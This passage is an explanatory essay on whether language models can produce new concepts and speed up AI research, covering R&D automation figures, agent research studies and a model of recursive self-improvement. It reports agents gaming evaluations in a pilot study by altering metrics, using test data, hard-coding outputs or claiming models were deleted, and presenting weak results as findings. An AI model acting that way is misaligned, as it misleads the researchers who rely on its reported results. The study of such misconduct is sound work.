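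His company's demonstration doesn't settle it either. An engineer asked its system to design a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system proposed a layered lattice with scales like a butterfly's wing. The Transformer journalist and her editor then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced a similar design that looked passable to them, although they admit they aren't experts. Scientists had been publishing on such lattices for decades, so neither system needed a new idea.

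Recent mathematics is a harder test, because if the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up, Claude helped to produce something that no text contained. Cao could fairly reply that a mathematician took part and that Lean, which checked the proof, is the kind of symbolic procedure he recommends. But Lean only checked the steps, so the ideas must have come from Claude, the mathematician or both. Proving an old conjecture may also take less originality than inventing a concept like entropy. Mathematicians will have to judge whether the proof contains new concepts or a very long combination of familiar ones.

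A cleaner experiment would be to train a model only on text from before some concept existed and see whether it arrives at the concept by itself. But it is hard to find enough old text to train a capable model, and to keep later knowledge out of that text.

Invented names, if anything, count slightly against Cao's argument. `sheet_deduper` is new, and it suggests a package that somebody might want to write. LLMs routinely produce this kind of novelty, but they often fail to tell good new ideas from bad ones. For example, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. A more flexible web of concepts would generate more candidates, but a person or system would still have to choose among them.

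## Could language models help to build a more capable successor?

Even if no LLM ever learns to tell good new ideas from bad ones, LLMs could speed up the research that leads people to a better kind of system. LLMs would have to do useful research, and someone would have to be able to tell their good results from their bad ones. That could be enough to find one better method. Some people go further and expect recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system speeds up the search for the next one. For progress to keep accelerating by itself, each improvement must speed up research by more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

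### How much AI research do LLMs already do?

Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of the code Claude writes has become the bottleneck. Anthropic calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process can save at most the time that part took. If writing code takes half of a project's time, making it instantaneous only doubles the project's speed.

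Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which covers more than code. It uses a scale that Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures who does the work, not how good the results were or how much faster the research went. Outsiders may soon be able to check, since Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*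 that the company plans to give independent evaluators much the same access as its employees.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of a human researcher, but that figure includes time spent on dead ends. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. People still set the priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these numbers.

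Estimates of the speed-up rely heavily on staff's own reports. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as fast, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier study that measured how fast experienced programmers worked in 2025, instead of relying on their estimates, found that AI had slowed them down.

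Small surveys can also understate what a model can do. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this conclusion rested mainly on the answers of 16 employees.

### Engineering and open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to run the model, graphics processors for experiments and access to the web. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

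The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents started from ideas much like those of the original researchers and tested them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated. These tests were too weak to support the negative results, but the agents presented the results as real findings. They also dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

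The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, much like the models that warned a package might not exist and then used it anyway.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on the same questions, so six days was a demanding test. Still, a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in nearly all the same ways. The agents fell short as researchers, but invented functions can't have been the reason, because the agents wrote the code and the experiments ran. This counts against the claim that LLMs can't help to find a successor because they invent names.

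Agents do better when the goal is to improve a numerical score. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the best published models for 20 scientific benchmarks, with tasks such as finding dead trees in images and estimating power flow in electricity grids. Each run lasted up to 12 hours on eight graphics processors. On every benchmark, at least one agent beat the published model. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four, improved on the published models by 10.4% on average, and GPT-5.4, the weakest, by 4.4%.

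Almost all the gains came from standard engineering, such as tuning settings and enlarging networks. On a benchmark of Mars images, for example, Claude swapped one well-known object detector for another, which raised the score for finding cones from 16.5 to 30.4. Claude rarely drew ideas from the science itself. But when the researchers added instructions for developing ideas and managing experiments, its average rose to 20.1% and its ideas became more varied. So part of the shortfall came from the agent's setup, which people could fix without changing the model.

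### When the invention is a finding

An invented function usually causes an error when someone runs the code, but an invented finding does not. If an agent reports that a new training method cuts errors by 12% without having run the experiment, its paper looks just like one that reports a real result.

Invented citations are easier to catch. Searching for the title shows whether the article exists, just as searching a registry shows whether a package exists, although an invented citation produces no error message to prompt the search. A search also won't catch a real article that doesn't support the claim, or a real package that is wrong for the job.

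Zhong and colleagues measured how often an agent's results were invalid. In a pilot study, they gave an agent 12 tasks in the form in which the original researchers had released them. It gamed the evaluation on five of them, in one or more of these ways:

- It scored itself on a favourable part of the test data only.
- It used the test data to choose or adjust its model.
- It changed the official measure or the program that computes it.
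- It wrote the final outputs directly into the code, copied old predictions, or claimed that somebody had accidentally deleted its real models.

Only the last of these is clearly fabrication, so 5 in 12 is an upper limit on its rate in this pilot. The sample is also too small to give a reliable rate. Even if the tasks were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 72%. Gaming also does not require an intention to deceive, because many of the original projects lacked clear measures or fixed test data.

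In the main study, the researchers cleaned up every task, hid the test data from the agent, and used a second agent to compute the scores and a third to look for misconduct. The third agent found none. The auditing agents had caught every known case in the pilot, and people who checked a sample of the runs they had judged clean agreed with them. Because the researchers cleaned up the tasks and hid the test data at the same time, we can't tell which change mattered more. Preparing the tasks also took a lot of human work.

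Agents can take over some of the checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the test's ceiling 15 months later. But rerunning the code wouldn't expose an agent that had written false results into its program, because the program would output the same numbers again.

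Even a modest false-positive rate can make most reported improvements false when real improvements are rare. Suppose agents test 100 ideas, and five really help. If the agents report all five as successes, along with 10% of the other 95, about two-thirds of the reported improvements are false. A second, independent test that catches 90% of the false ones and keeps all five real ones would leave about one false report among six.

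That second test requires training more models when the idea is a new training method. This can be very expensive, because some improvements help only large models. By contrast, checking whether a package name is invented takes one lookup.

### When feedback dies out and when it sustains itself

Suppose a company measures its progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training an equally good model takes half as much computing power. The number of researchers and computers stays the same, and the first doubling takes a year. Each further doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, because the easy ideas are gone, but the improved AI also speeds up the research.

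| Research speeds up with each doubling by a factor of | Months for the first four doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 16, 21, 28 | 50 years |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 3 | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | just under 3 years |

With a factor of 1.5, the problems get harder faster than the AI speeds up the work, so the feedback dies out. With a factor of 2, progress is steady. With a factor of 3, progress accelerates without new researchers or computers, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration.

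Taken literally, a factor of 3 produces infinitely many doublings within 36 months, so something else would have to limit the growth. One such limit could be delay, since a company has to train and test a new system before using it for research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay separately from the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty.

Ten doublings make training about 1,000 times more efficient, even if the feedback dies out. The indirect route therefore doesn't depend on progress accelerating. Weaker feedback delays a better method but doesn't rule it out.

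### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort, which they put at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year
- how much research effort grows when AI gains one point on the index, which is unknown
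- how many points a given growth in efficiency adds, which they put at about 6.5 (so tripling the efficiency adds about seven points)

Without more people or computers, those seven points alone would have to triple the research effort to keep up the current pace, so each point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised productivity by about 9%. At 15% a point, research would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger.

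The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. In one newer estimate they cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it. If the true speed-up was only twofold, each point added about 4%, which is below both thresholds. Research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold since agents became common, which would raise the threshold again. Better measurements of how much agents speed up research would do more to settle this than a better model.

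Any acceleration could also be short. If training has two steps that cost the same and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by just under half, and further progress on that step barely lowers it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI helps with some parts of model training more than others. A shortage of data or computing power for experiments could also stop an acceleration.

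They think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than across all abilities. AI systems might then become extremely good at making training cheaper while their judgement about research improved slowly. But they also describe how narrow progress could spread. A system optimizing only for higher benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from little data and updates a model's weights while the model is in use. Patel and Karpathy say today's LLMs lack something close to this kind of learning.
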